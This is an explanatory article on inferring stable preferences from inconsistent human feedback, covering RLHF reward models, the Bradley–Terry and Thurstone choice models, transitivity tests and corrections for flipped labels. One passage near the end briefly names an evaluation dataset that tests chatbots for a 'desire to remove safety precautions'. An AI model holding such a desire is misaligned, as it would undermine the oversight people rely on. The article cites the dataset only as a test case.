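# Inferring a person's true preferences from noisy, inconsistent feedback: when a stable ground-truth preference can be assumed

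## What a true preference could mean, and why feedback obscures it

Preference inference means trying to work out what a person wants from what they choose, rate or do. Economists use purchases and psychologists use questionnaires. AI developers use people's judgements of chatbot answers to train the chatbot, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most methods assume that a fixed ranking or utility, the "true" or "ground-truth" preference, underlies a person's answers, and that the answers vary around it. People's answers certainly vary, but it is less clear that they vary around a fixed preference.

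Annotators judge AI outputs so that developers can train on the judgements. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found inconsistent ratings from two annotators in PRISM, a dataset of such judgements. One annotator rated the same neutral chatbot reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. The other saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a stock greeting on three occasions, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

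Averaging the ratings gives a learner (whatever person or program is drawing the inference) 70.5 for the reply about Kanye and about 53 for the greeting. The 70.5 might be a fair summary, because the reply looks balanced on one reading and evasive on another, and the average falls between those judgments. The 53 may not summarise any opinion, because it is hard to imagine an opinion of "Hi there!" that produces a rating of 10 on one occasion and 100 on another. The ratings alone do not separate the two cases, so a learner has to look at what the annotators were rating.

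### Preferences, utilities and rewards

A preference is a comparison of options from someone's point of view, as when Ann prefers A to B. If A and B are exactly equal to her, she is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes two properties that most theories add. Ann's preferences are *complete* if, for every pair of options, she either prefers one or is indifferent. They are *transitive* if, whenever she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.

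Transitivity and completeness are both stronger assumptions than they seem. If a thousand cups of coffee contain from 0 to 999 grains of sugar, each with one grain more than the last, Ann can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and finds them equally good. She still prefers the first cup to the last, so her indifference is not transitive. Her preferences may also be incomplete, because she may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. This differs from indifference, since if she were indifferent, saving one extra minor tomb would be enough to give her a preference, and it probably isn't.

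A utility is a number assigned to an option, with higher numbers for more preferred options. Only complete and transitive preferences have a utility function that matches them exactly. So far the numbers show only order, so 1, 2, 3 describes the same ranking as 1, 10, 1000. Economists usually use gambles to give the gaps between the numbers a meaning. If Ann is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin flip between A and C, then B's utility is halfway between those of A and C.

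A reward function is the machine-learning version of the same idea. It scores outcomes or actions by how much someone wants them. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The value of a course of action is the sum of the rewards at each step. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that this sum also assumes each step is scored only from the situation at that moment. A reward function therefore cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise unless the description of the situation includes the promise.

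### What counts as feedback

Broadly, feedback is any behaviour from which a learner infers a preference. In a pairwise choice, the person says which of two options is better. In a rating, the person scores one option alone, on a scale of 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, or with a thumbs up or down. In a demonstration, the person does the task and the learner infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes several versions of this approach, from a robot arm that copies an expert to models that learn from the behaviour of large populations.

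The format used to collect feedback affects which preferences get recorded. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert contrasts a five-point comparison scale whose midpoint means "about the same" with the eight-point scale that the AI company Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models, which has no midpoint. An annotator who cannot separate two answers has to lean one way on the eight-point scale, and the data records that lean as a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further, arguing that an interface that forbids the answer "I can't compare these" can make a fully rational person look error-prone. Her forced picks may well vary, and a model that assumes complete preferences can only treat that variation as error. Clicks can mislead for a different reason. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*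 (2024) observes that people click on things that do them no good and do not reflect their values.

RLHF mostly uses pairwise choices. Developers show annotators two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the annotators' graded judgements to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so "slightly better" and "far better" count the same. Developers then train a *reward model*, a separate model that scores answers, so that the chosen answers tend to score above the rejected ones. They usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Ghafouri and colleagues note that this procedure assumes that the annotator has a preference, that the task captures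 it, and that pooling the annotators recovers the true signal where they disagree.

### Why one person gives different answers

Some inconsistency is just random slips. One PRISM annotator gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that did nothing except repeat the user's own words. The 1 is a sensible verdict on a broken answer, and the 47 looks like someone who wasn't reading. Slips have no direction, so over enough repetitions they cancel and the average approaches what the person thinks. (Near the end of a scale even this fails a little, since a slip from 1 has almost nowhere to go but up.)

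Averaging more feedback does not remove systematic bias. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked one group of students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave a second group the mug first and asked what price they would sell it for. Both groups could go home with either the mug or money, yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Asking more sellers would only have made the $7.12 estimate more precise. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out that the two valuations conflict, but nothing in the experiment shows whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, and that calling either one biased assumes there is a correct valuation to compare it with.

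People also change their answers because they are uncertain about the options. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, cite surveys in which American workers, on average, rated their own employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. A worker who puts all her retirement savings into those shares, learns how risky they are and sells has reversed her choice without changing what she wants. Asking her again would not have corrected her first choice, because she lacked information about the risk. Such information may arrive slowly. After Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, wiping out employees' savings in company stock, workers at other American firms did little to cut their own holdings.

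A person may also have no settled view. Survey researchers call it a *non-attitude* when someone answers a question without holding any opinion on it, as the annotator of the greeting perhaps did. A *constructed preference* is one that the person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, which is how Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the 87 and the 54. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incomplete preferences that further thought might complete in exactly one way, in several different ways, or not at all. The learner has something to discover if there is exactly one way, but if there are several, the outcome is open until the person settles on one, and the learner's questions may influence which.

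It is hard to tell from a pair of ratings which of these produced them. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. One annotator gave the maximum of 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference that followed the surface wording. They may be right, but an annotator who misunderstood the second request's technical phrasing or clicked on the wrong end of the scale would have given the same two ratings. A clearer explanation would address the misunderstanding, while a second try would address the misclick.

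Two annotators can each be consistent and still disagree with each other, because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking them again would not reveal an error by either one. A developer can fit a separate reward model to each person, but this only helps if each person's preferences are stable. Most datasets can't show whether they are, because annotators rarely rate the same output twice. Two conflicting labels might come from people with firm and opposite views, or from people who would each have answered differently the next day. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), even methods meant to respect many viewpoints commonly treat preferences as homogeneous and static.

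### Three senses of "true preference"

On the most modest reading, a true preference is a *latent variable*, a hidden quantity that the learner posits because it predicts what the person will choose. It need not correspond to anything in the person's mind, and it is judged by how well it predicts those choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, and some economists still hold that preferences only describe patterns of choice.

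On a more demanding reading, a person's true preference is what they would choose if they had the same aims but made no mistakes. Beshears and colleagues treat many real choices as the joint product of true preferences and decision errors, and they want to recover the true preferences. Infante and colleagues, who criticize the idea, call this "preference purification", in which the economist reconstructs the preferences someone would have acted on if their reasoning had not gone wrong.

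On the third reading, a true preference is what the person *would endorse on informed reflection*. The philosopher Richard Arneson describes these as the preferences a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full information and no reasoning errors. Such reflection can change someone's aims as well as correct their mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to work out what a given person would prefer after it.

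The three senses of preference often coincide, as when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, an example from Beshears and colleagues. They can diverge when a person decides how much to save. Their paper uses a standard model in which a person counts today's gains and losses in full, but multiplies all later ones by a factor β (here one half) simply because they come later, and by a further factor δ for each period of delay. Suppose δ is 0.8 and the person has three options. She can spend everything, join a modest savings plan in which she gives up 4 units of satisfaction today and gets 6 next period, or join a larger plan in which she gives up 10 and gets 13.

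| Sense of "true preference" | Spend everything | Modest plan | Larger plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts today's choice (β = 0.5, δ = 0.8) | **0** | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| Without the pull of the present (β = 1, δ = 0.8) | 0 | **0.8** | 0.4 |
| On reflection, later counts as much as now (β = 1, δ = 1) | 0 | 2 | **3** |

A different plan wins in each row. The top row correctly predicts that she will spend everything today. In the middle row, her extra impatience about the present counts as a mistake. Her own behaviour gives this some support, because she would pick the modest plan if asked one period ahead, when β shrinks both the cost and the benefit. The bottom row applies if she thinks it over and finds no reason why her later self should count for less, a position that Beshears and colleagues trace to Frank Ramsey and other economists. Someone else might reflect just as carefully and keep the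 discount.

A method for inferring preferences has to target one of the senses in these rows, and methods differ in which one they target. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) associates inverse reinforcement learning with the preferences that behaviour reveals, and methods that try to remove cognitive biases with "informed preferences". RLHF is harder to place. Its developers train the reward model to predict annotators' choices, which fits the latent-variable sense. But they then train the chatbot to score highly as if a higher score meant a better answer for the user, which requires the score to measure something closer to one of the other two senses.

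A shop forecasting ice cream sales only needs to predict what people will buy, but a pension adviser who predicts that a client will spend everything would serve her badly by helping her do it. For any method, we therefore need to know which sense of true preference it requires, and when it can assume that the person has such a preference and that it is stable. Ghafouri and colleagues offer a first set of conditions for RLHF: the annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, their views last, and the interface does not distort those views. They expect many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer to meet these conditions, but are much less confident about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

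## Treating inconsistency as random error around a fixed utility

If a person's utilities are fixed, the usual explanation for her inconsistent answers is random error. On this view, someone who picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday values each option the same on both days, but her impression of those values varies randomly, and on Tuesday B seemed better. Economists call this a random utility model, and the Bradley–Terry model is one version of it.

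### A fixed utility and a fresh error

Suppose Ann compares two handwriting samples, A and B, many times over. Their utilities to her are u_A and u_B, and these never change. Each time she looks, new random errors, ε_A and ε_B, shift her impressions of the two samples, and she picks the one with the larger total. So she picks A whenever

u_A − u_B > ε_B − ε_A

Suppose a person's utility for A is 1 higher than for B. If the errors on one occasion are −0.4 for A and +0.9 for B, then B looks better by 0.3 and she picks B. Over many repetitions, how often she picks A depends only on the utility gap and the error distribution. Anyone who knows the distribution can therefore infer the gap from how often she picks A.

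The psychologist Thurstone built the first model of this kind in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He started from the observation that a person judges the same pair differently on different occasions, whether the items are weights, shades of grey, handwriting samples or children's drawings. He placed each item on a scale at its most common impression, with the other impressions spread around it. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and did not think he had found it in the observer's head. In *Three Psychophysical Laws* he added that nothing outside the judgements can show whether one of them is correct, so his proportions count similar judgements rather than correct ones. In the terms of the previous section, his scale value is a latent variable. Later work calls the deviations "errors", which suggests that the typical impression is the right one, a claim Thurstone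 did not make.

McFadden (1976) points out in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that the same choice probabilities arise whether one person draws a new utility function for every choice or an experimenter draws people at random from a population, each with fixed utilities, and asks each of them once. A 75% share for A could therefore come from Ann alone, if her utilities vary from choice to choice, or from a population in which three-quarters of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B.

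### From errors to choice probabilities

In Thurstone's simplest case, every option has independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation σ. The difference between two such errors is also normal, with standard deviation √2·σ, so

P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / (√2·σ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. This is the probit model. If Ann picks A 75% of the time, a table of the normal distribution gives z ≈ 0.67, which puts A ahead by 0.67 × 1.41, or about 0.95 standard deviations of a single error.

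The Bradley–Terry model follows from a different distribution, the Gumbel, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. (McFadden calls it "Weibull" and psychologists often call it "double exponential".) The chance that a Gumbel error falls below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Write Δ for the gap u_A − u_B, and suppose A's error happens to be t. Ann then picks A if B's error is below t + Δ, which has probability exp(−e^(−t)·e^(−Δ)). Her overall chance of picking A is the average of this over all the values t could take. Substituting s for e^(−t) turns that average into the integral of e^(−s(1 + e^(−Δ))) over s from zero to infinity, which gives

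P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B))

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this formula for pairs in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the version for any number of options without mentioning errors. He assumed that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, and showed that each option's probability must then be its score divided by the sum of the scores of all the options. If the score is e^u, this is the formula above with more terms in the denominator. Economists call it the logit model. McFadden reports that independent and identically distributed errors produce Luce's formula only if they follow a Gumbel distribution.

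Almost all RLHF data consists of choices between pairs, which can't confirm that the errors are Gumbel. John Yellott proved in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) that several other error distributions give exactly the same probabilities for pairs, and that the Gumbel becomes unique only when people choose among three options.

### What inconsistent choices reveal

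Suppose Ann picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of 3 to 1 mean that each gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. The gaps add up, so A is ahead of C by 2 ln 3 = ln 9. The odds are 9 to 1, and the model predicts that she will pick A over C 90% of the time, although she has never compared them. Thurstone's normal errors predict 91%. It would take thousands of comparisons to tell these two predictions apart, so for options this close together the choice between the two curves hardly matters. (Noise that is lopsided in a way that differs from option to option is a more serious matter.)

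Now suppose she does compare A with C, and picks A only 60% of the time. That share implies a utility gap of ln 1.5, or 0.41, but the other two pairs imply a gap of 2.20, so no three utilities fit all three figures. With few comparisons, the mismatch might be luck. If the true rate were 90%, she would pick A three times or fewer out of five about 8% of the time. She would pick A twelve times or fewer out of twenty in only about one in 2,400 sets of twenty comparisons.

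A learner who fits the Bradley–Terry model to these shares anyway gets no warning of the misfit. With the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting utilities predict 62%, 62% and 73%. All three predictions are wrong, but the ranking A, B, C looks reasonable.

The inconsistency in Ann's choices is useful because it lets the learner estimate the size of the gaps between her utilities. If she picked A over B every time, a gap of 5 would fit, a gap of 10 would fit slightly better, and a gap of 20 better still, so the learner would know only the order. In the previous section, gambles gave meaning to the gaps between utilities. Here, the spread of the random error provides the unit for measuring them.

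Choice frequencies measure how much better an option is relative to how hard the comparison is. Almost everyone picks $11 over $10 every time, because the amounts are easy to compare. Someone might well pick one flat over another only 60% of the time, even though the difference matters to her far more than a dollar, because flats are hard to compare. The learner can therefore read choice frequencies as strength of preference only if all the comparisons are about equally hard.

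Even when the model is right, choices don't fully determine the utilities. Adding 100 to all of Ann's utilities changes no choice, so the learner can recover them only up to an added constant. Doubling both the utilities and the errors also changes no choice, so the learner cannot separate the scale of the utilities from the amount of noise. Modellers usually fix the noise at a standard value. But *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, notes that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing", and the noise level matters when comparing two people. If Ben picks A over B 90% of the time and Ann only 75%, Ben may care more about the difference, or he may just choose more carefully.

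### How developers fit a reward model

Developers fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt x with chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, they maximise the sum, over all comparisons, of

log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model scores answer A above answer B by ln 3, a choice of A adds ln 0.75, about −0.29, to the log-likelihood, and a choice of B adds ln 0.25, about −1.39. When three in four annotators choose A, a lead of exactly ln 3 gives the highest total. A larger lead would raise the combined contribution of the three who chose A by less than it would lower the contribution of the one who chose B.

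This requires several judgements of the same pair, which are rare in RLHF. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with public chatbot arenas, where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. One arena collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with about N/2 comparisons. Even in theory, the minimum number needed to estimate N separate scores grows like N log N. Reward modelling works only because a neural network predicts the score from features of the text and so pools evidence across similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is a smooth enough function of those features, the network's score differences approach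 the true ones as the data grows.

The noise that sets the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores comes mostly from different annotators judging different answers that look alike to the network, and seldom from one annotator contradicting herself. McFadden's equivalence means that the formula treats all of this noise as random error around one utility, though it is unclear whose utility that would be.

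The proof also shows that the error in an estimated gap grows sharply as the choice probability nears 0 or 1, so Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. The error grows because, in the formula, going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the gap, as much as going from 50% to 91%. But when the researchers simulated annotators who compared only very close pairs, the two middle-ranked of ten answers to each prompt, the labels often failed to produce a useful reward model.

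### Demonstrations, corrections and the off switch

A person who shows a robot how to cross a room has also chosen among the possible ways to cross it. Reinforcement learning usually models such choices with *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(β·r), where r is its reward and β measures how reliably the person picks high-reward options. This is Luce's formula with β·r in place of the utility. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. By the variance formula in *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a β of 1 corresponds to Gumbel errors with a standard deviation of about 1.28 units of reward, and a β of 10 to about 0.13.

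Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the formula a second justification that doesn't require Gumbel errors. They assume that a person settles for good enough, so her choices fall short of the best possible reward by a set amount on average. Of all the probability distributions that fit this assumption, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, meaning it adds the fewest further assumptions. β is lower when her average shortfall is larger.

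They argue more broadly that nearly any human behaviour can count as feedback of this kind. The learner needs to specify the set of options the person was choosing from and a "grounding" that translates each option into something the robot could do, because reward functions score robot behaviour, not button presses.

| Feedback | What the person did | What the learner compares it with |
|---|---|---|
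| Comparison | Picked one of two robot trajectories | The other trajectory |
| Demonstration | Performed the task herself | Every other way of performing it |
| Correction | Pushed the robot's arm partway through | Every other push she could have given |
| Off switch | Stopped the robot | Letting it carry on |
| State of the room | Left her shoes lined up by the door | Every other state she could have left it in |

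If a person presses the off switch, for instance, the robot interprets this as "do what you have done so far, then stay still". It infers that stopping there probably has more reward than what it was about to do.

Each piece of feedback then updates the robot's beliefs by Bayes' rule. The new probability of a reward function is proportional to its old probability times the probability that the person would have behaved this way if that were her reward function. Suppose a robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that its owner wants to protect a rug. If she does, walking round the rug is worth 2 more to her than walking across. If she doesn't, it is worth 1 less, because it takes longer. With β = 1, she would walk round 88% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. After she walks round once, the probability that she wants to protect the rug rises from 50% to 77%. After she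 does it again, it rises to 91%. If she then walks across, it drops to 64%.

These figures depend heavily on β, which the robot has to assume or estimate. With β = 3, seeing her walk round once would have taken the probability to 95%. If the robot assumed that she never errs, it would conclude from each choice that the chosen option had at least as much reward as every alternative. Her first walk round would rule out that she doesn't mind the rug, and her walk across it would rule out that she does, so the robot could neither explain her choices nor learn from them.

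*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the error-free limit of Jeon and colleagues' framework to measure how far different kinds of feedback narrow down the reward. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed it most, because each one shows a preference over many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, because they can rank trajectories that nobody would demonstrate.

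### The assumptions, and how choices could refute them

All of these inferences rest on four assumptions: the person's utilities stay the same each time she chooses, her errors for different options are independent, the errors follow a distribution of known shape and spread, and the other options available don't affect how she compares A with B. Any of these assumptions can be false, and her choices sometimes show that one is.

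Luce's formula can give implausible predictions when a new option closely resembles an existing one. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Under the formula, the odds between the car and the red bus must stay even, and the two buses are equally good, so each of the three now gets a third of the trips. Presumably the commuter would really go on driving half the time and split the other half between the buses. Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and McFadden tells the same story with a pony and two bicycles of different colours.

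The problem comes from assuming that errors are independent. Whatever makes the red bus appealing on a given morning, such as rain, makes the blue one appealing too. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the assumption about irrelevant options "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model with correlated errors. The lecture slides *Nested logit models* describe another fix, which is to model the choice between car and bus first and then the choice of bus. If the buses are perfect substitutes, the car is still chosen half the time.

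Reward models seem to avoid the problem because annotators see only two answers at a time, but it does arise when learning from demonstrations. If a thousand nearly identical routes cross the rug and only one goes round it, the Boltzmann formula counts each crossing as a separate option. A robot that sees its owner walk round would then greatly overestimate how much she cares about the rug. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that the learner has to guess which options the person was choosing from, and a wrong guess can lead to the wrong reward.

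Thurstone knew that errors might be correlated or unequal. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both handwriting samples, while a very fine sample can make the one beside it look worse. His full law therefore has a separate spread for each item and a correlation between their errors, and only his simplest case sets the spreads equal. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he showed that assuming equal spreads can give the wrong gaps between items. If the spread of people's impressions is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B, then B can beat A 71% of the time and C can beat B 71% of the time, even though the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. A learner who assumes equal spreads would conclude that the two gaps are the same.

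Psychologists test the assumption of a fixed utility with *stochastic transitivity*, which applies transitivity to choice frequencies. Suppose a person chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. *Weak* stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least half the time. *Strong* stochastic transitivity requires the percentage for A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two. Ann's 75%, 75% and 60% pass the weak test but fail the strong one, which requires the third figure to be at least 75%. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's simplest case both imply the strong version.

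A more flexible version of Thurstone's model can't reconcile Ann's choices with fixed utilities either. With normal errors, A must still beat C at least 75% of the time, whatever the spreads and correlations of the errors, because the spread of the difference between A and C cannot exceed the sum of the spreads of the other two differences. If the 60% isn't luck, it needs a different kind of explanation. One possibility is that Ann's ranking changes between occasions. If she ranks the samples A, B, C on 60% of occasions, B, C, A on 15%, C, A, B on 15% and C, B, A on the remaining 10%, she will produce exactly these figures without making any errors.

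*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student named Jim who regularly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places: the alumni center, the business library and the coffee shop. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each 20 times out of 30. Her choices form a cycle and fail even the weak test. But she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking on any given day is transitive.

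Fitted to her choices, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three places the same utility, so it predicts a 50% chance of either option in every choice. But a learner who knew the day of the week could predict every choice, because the variation that the model attributes to random error comes entirely from her preferences changing with the day. One could still write her choices as a fixed utility plus an error if the errors could follow any joint distribution, but that utility would be an average over Monday, Wednesday and Friday and would not describe her preferences on any of those days.

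Choices can contradict the assumption that a person always has a transitive ranking, even if that ranking shifts from day to day. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, both happen together at least 80% of the time, so A must beat C at least that often. If A beats C only 70% of the time, the choices pass the weak test, but no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this kind of test to a well-known 1969 experiment in which Amos Tversky had eight people choose among gambles, with 20 repetitions of every pair. Tversky had selected the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to intransitive choices, and many later authors cite the experiment as proof that preferences can be intransitive. Only one of the eight departed significantly from a mixture of transitive rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a similar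 experiment with 18 unselected students and three sets of gambles, and found significant departures in two of the 54 cases, both from the same student.

These results support transitivity, but they give much weaker support for a fixed utility, because the model that fits so well allows a person's ranking to differ from one answer to the next. (Some methods also allow for preferences that really are cyclic.) If Ann's answers pass such a test, she may have one ranking and make mistakes, or she may have several rankings and make no mistakes.

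### Whether reward models need more than the right order

Sun and colleagues ask whether reward models need the Bradley–Terry formula. If a developer has a chatbot write 500 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters, not the size of the gaps between them. Sun and colleagues call the requirement that scores put answers in the right order *order consistency*. It replaces the logistic curve with the much weaker assumption that annotators choose the truly better answer at least half the time, and do so more often as the true gap between the answers grows. Annotators who choose the worse answer more than half the time would break this assumption and need separate treatment.

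Order consistency allows a simpler method. The developer trains an ordinary classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison, then uses the classifier's output as the score. Sun and colleagues compared this method with Bradley–Terry, which models the difference between two scores, in over 12,000 runs with six base language models. They used existing reward models as stand-ins for annotators and varied the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 38%. The classifiers generally picked better answers, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose. Bradley–Terry did better only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, even though the simulated annotators' errors followed the logistic curve that the model assumes.

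A reward model only has to put answers in the right order to pick the best of 500, but some other uses also depend on the gaps between scores. Suppose one chatbot's answers always have a true score of 6, while another's score 10 half the time and 0 the other half. The first is better on average, 6 to 5. A reward model that scores these answers 1, 10 and 0 has them in the right order, but it gives the second chatbot the higher average, 5 to 1. In RLHF, developers usually train a chatbot to raise its average score while penalising it for drifting too far from the original model, and how much drift a better answer justifies depends on the gaps between scores.

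Order consistency also assumes a true utility. The experiment guaranteed that there was one, because every simulated annotator was a fixed reward model with noise added. Jim's adviser has no such order for a classifier to find, because any ranking of her three meeting places includes at least one pair for which she chooses the lower-ranked place two times out of three.

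## Correcting mislabelled comparisons and unreliable raters

If Ann picks A over B three times out of four, a Bradley–Terry learner infers that she finds A somewhat better. Many methods for handling noisy feedback would instead treat A as the right answer every time and the one choice of B as a mistake, perhaps a misclick, a swapped pair or the work of an annotator who wasn't reading. They are meant to recover what the learner would have inferred if every label had been correct.

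Papers on such methods often cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy. The estimate comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which compiled it from earlier work, including a finding of 19% to 37% for crowd workers. The paper defines a label as noisy if it disagrees with the ground truth, for example a domain expert's preference. The estimate is therefore a rate of disagreement, which is the same as an error rate only if each comparison has one right answer and the expert gave it.

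### Undoing a known flip rate

The simplest assumption is that every label has the same chance e of coming out reversed. Maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising a loss, which for one comparison is minus the log of the probability that the model assigns to the label. Write L(A) for the loss if the label is A, and L(B) for the loss if it is B. When the true label is A, the average loss over many flips is (1−e)·L(A) + e·L(B), which pulls the fit towards B. A corrected loss C should instead average out to the loss on the true label, whichever label that is:

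(1−e)·C(A) + e·C(B) = L(A)

(1−e)·C(B) + e·C(A) = L(B)

Multiplying the first equation by 1−e and the second by e, then subtracting, removes C(B). What remains on the left is C(A) times (1−e)² − e², which equals 1−2e. So

C(A) = [(1−e)·L(A) − e·L(B)] / (1−2e)

and C(B) is the same with A and B exchanged. Suppose e is 0.2 and the model gives A a probability of 0.9. The ordinary losses are 0.11 for label A and 2.30 for label B, and the corrected ones are −0.63 and 3.03. If A is the true label, the learner sees A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the corrected losses average 0.11, as they should.

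At e = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because the labels are random and carry no information about the preference. If e is above 0.5, a learner who knew it could reverse every label. But suppose e is unknown and 70% of the labels favour A. The person may prefer A, with 30% of the labels wrong, or prefer B, with 70% wrong. The labels alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart, so the learner has to assume that labels are right more often than not.

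*Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, proposed this kind of correction for classifiers. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applied it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score is a constant times the log of how much more probable training has made that answer. The corrected version, rDPO, has a guaranteed limit on the error in what the chatbot learns. This limit shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but a flip rate of e makes it larger by a factor of 1/(1−2e). To get the same guarantee as with no flips, a developer needs about 2.8 times as much data at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times as much at 40%, and 100 times as much at 45%.

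Developers also use a cruder remedy, label smoothing, which adds e·L(B) where the correction subtracts it. This keeps the model from becoming too confident, but moves its estimated probabilities further from the true ones. If A is always right and 20% of labels are flipped, ordinary training gives A a probability of 80%, while label smoothing gives it 68%.

For the logistic loss, the exact correction subtracts e/(1−2e) times the recorded winner's lead from the ordinary loss, so the corrected loss falls without limit as the lead grows. Conflicting labels on similar comparisons restrain this growth. But most pairs in RLHF data appear only once, and a network flexible enough to memorise them can keep widening each recorded winner's lead, even when the label is wrong.

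### How much damage flips do

Ordinary training already tolerates a lot of symmetric noise, where every label has the same probability e of being flipped. If the true share of choices for A is p, the recorded share is e + (1−2e)·p. With e = 0.2, a true share of 75% is recorded as 65%, which understates the gap but keeps A ahead.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a similar result for DPO and several related losses, all without noise correction. They consider two kinds of prompts that call for opposite answers and form two clusters in the model's internal representations. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the trained model ranks almost every new pair correctly until the flip rate e is close to one half. The flip rate must stay below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly as √(log N / N), where N is the number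 of comparisons. As the flip rate reaches one half, the error rate rises almost linearly to 50%. When the clusters overlap more, the data needed to stay accurate grows at least as fast as 1/(1−2e)², as it does for rDPO.

For example, if each label in a cluster has a 45% chance of being flipped, a majority vote is wrong about 25% of the time with 20 labels, but less than 0.1% of the time with 1,000.

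To check the theorem, Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on datasets that Anthropic built to test chatbots for particular behaviours, with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. As the share of flipped labels rose, accuracy fell later for "willingness to make acausal trades", whose two clusters lie far apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", whose clusters lie closer together. Both datasets have clear answers by design, so they are a favourable case.

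Gao and colleagues tested the effect of label noise on summaries and chatbot replies, using a large reward model as the source of correct labels. Up to a noise rate of about 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against the original model by less than 10 points. Beyond 40%, the same increase in noise lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45%, the trained model won more than half of its comparisons.

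### Building the flips into the prediction

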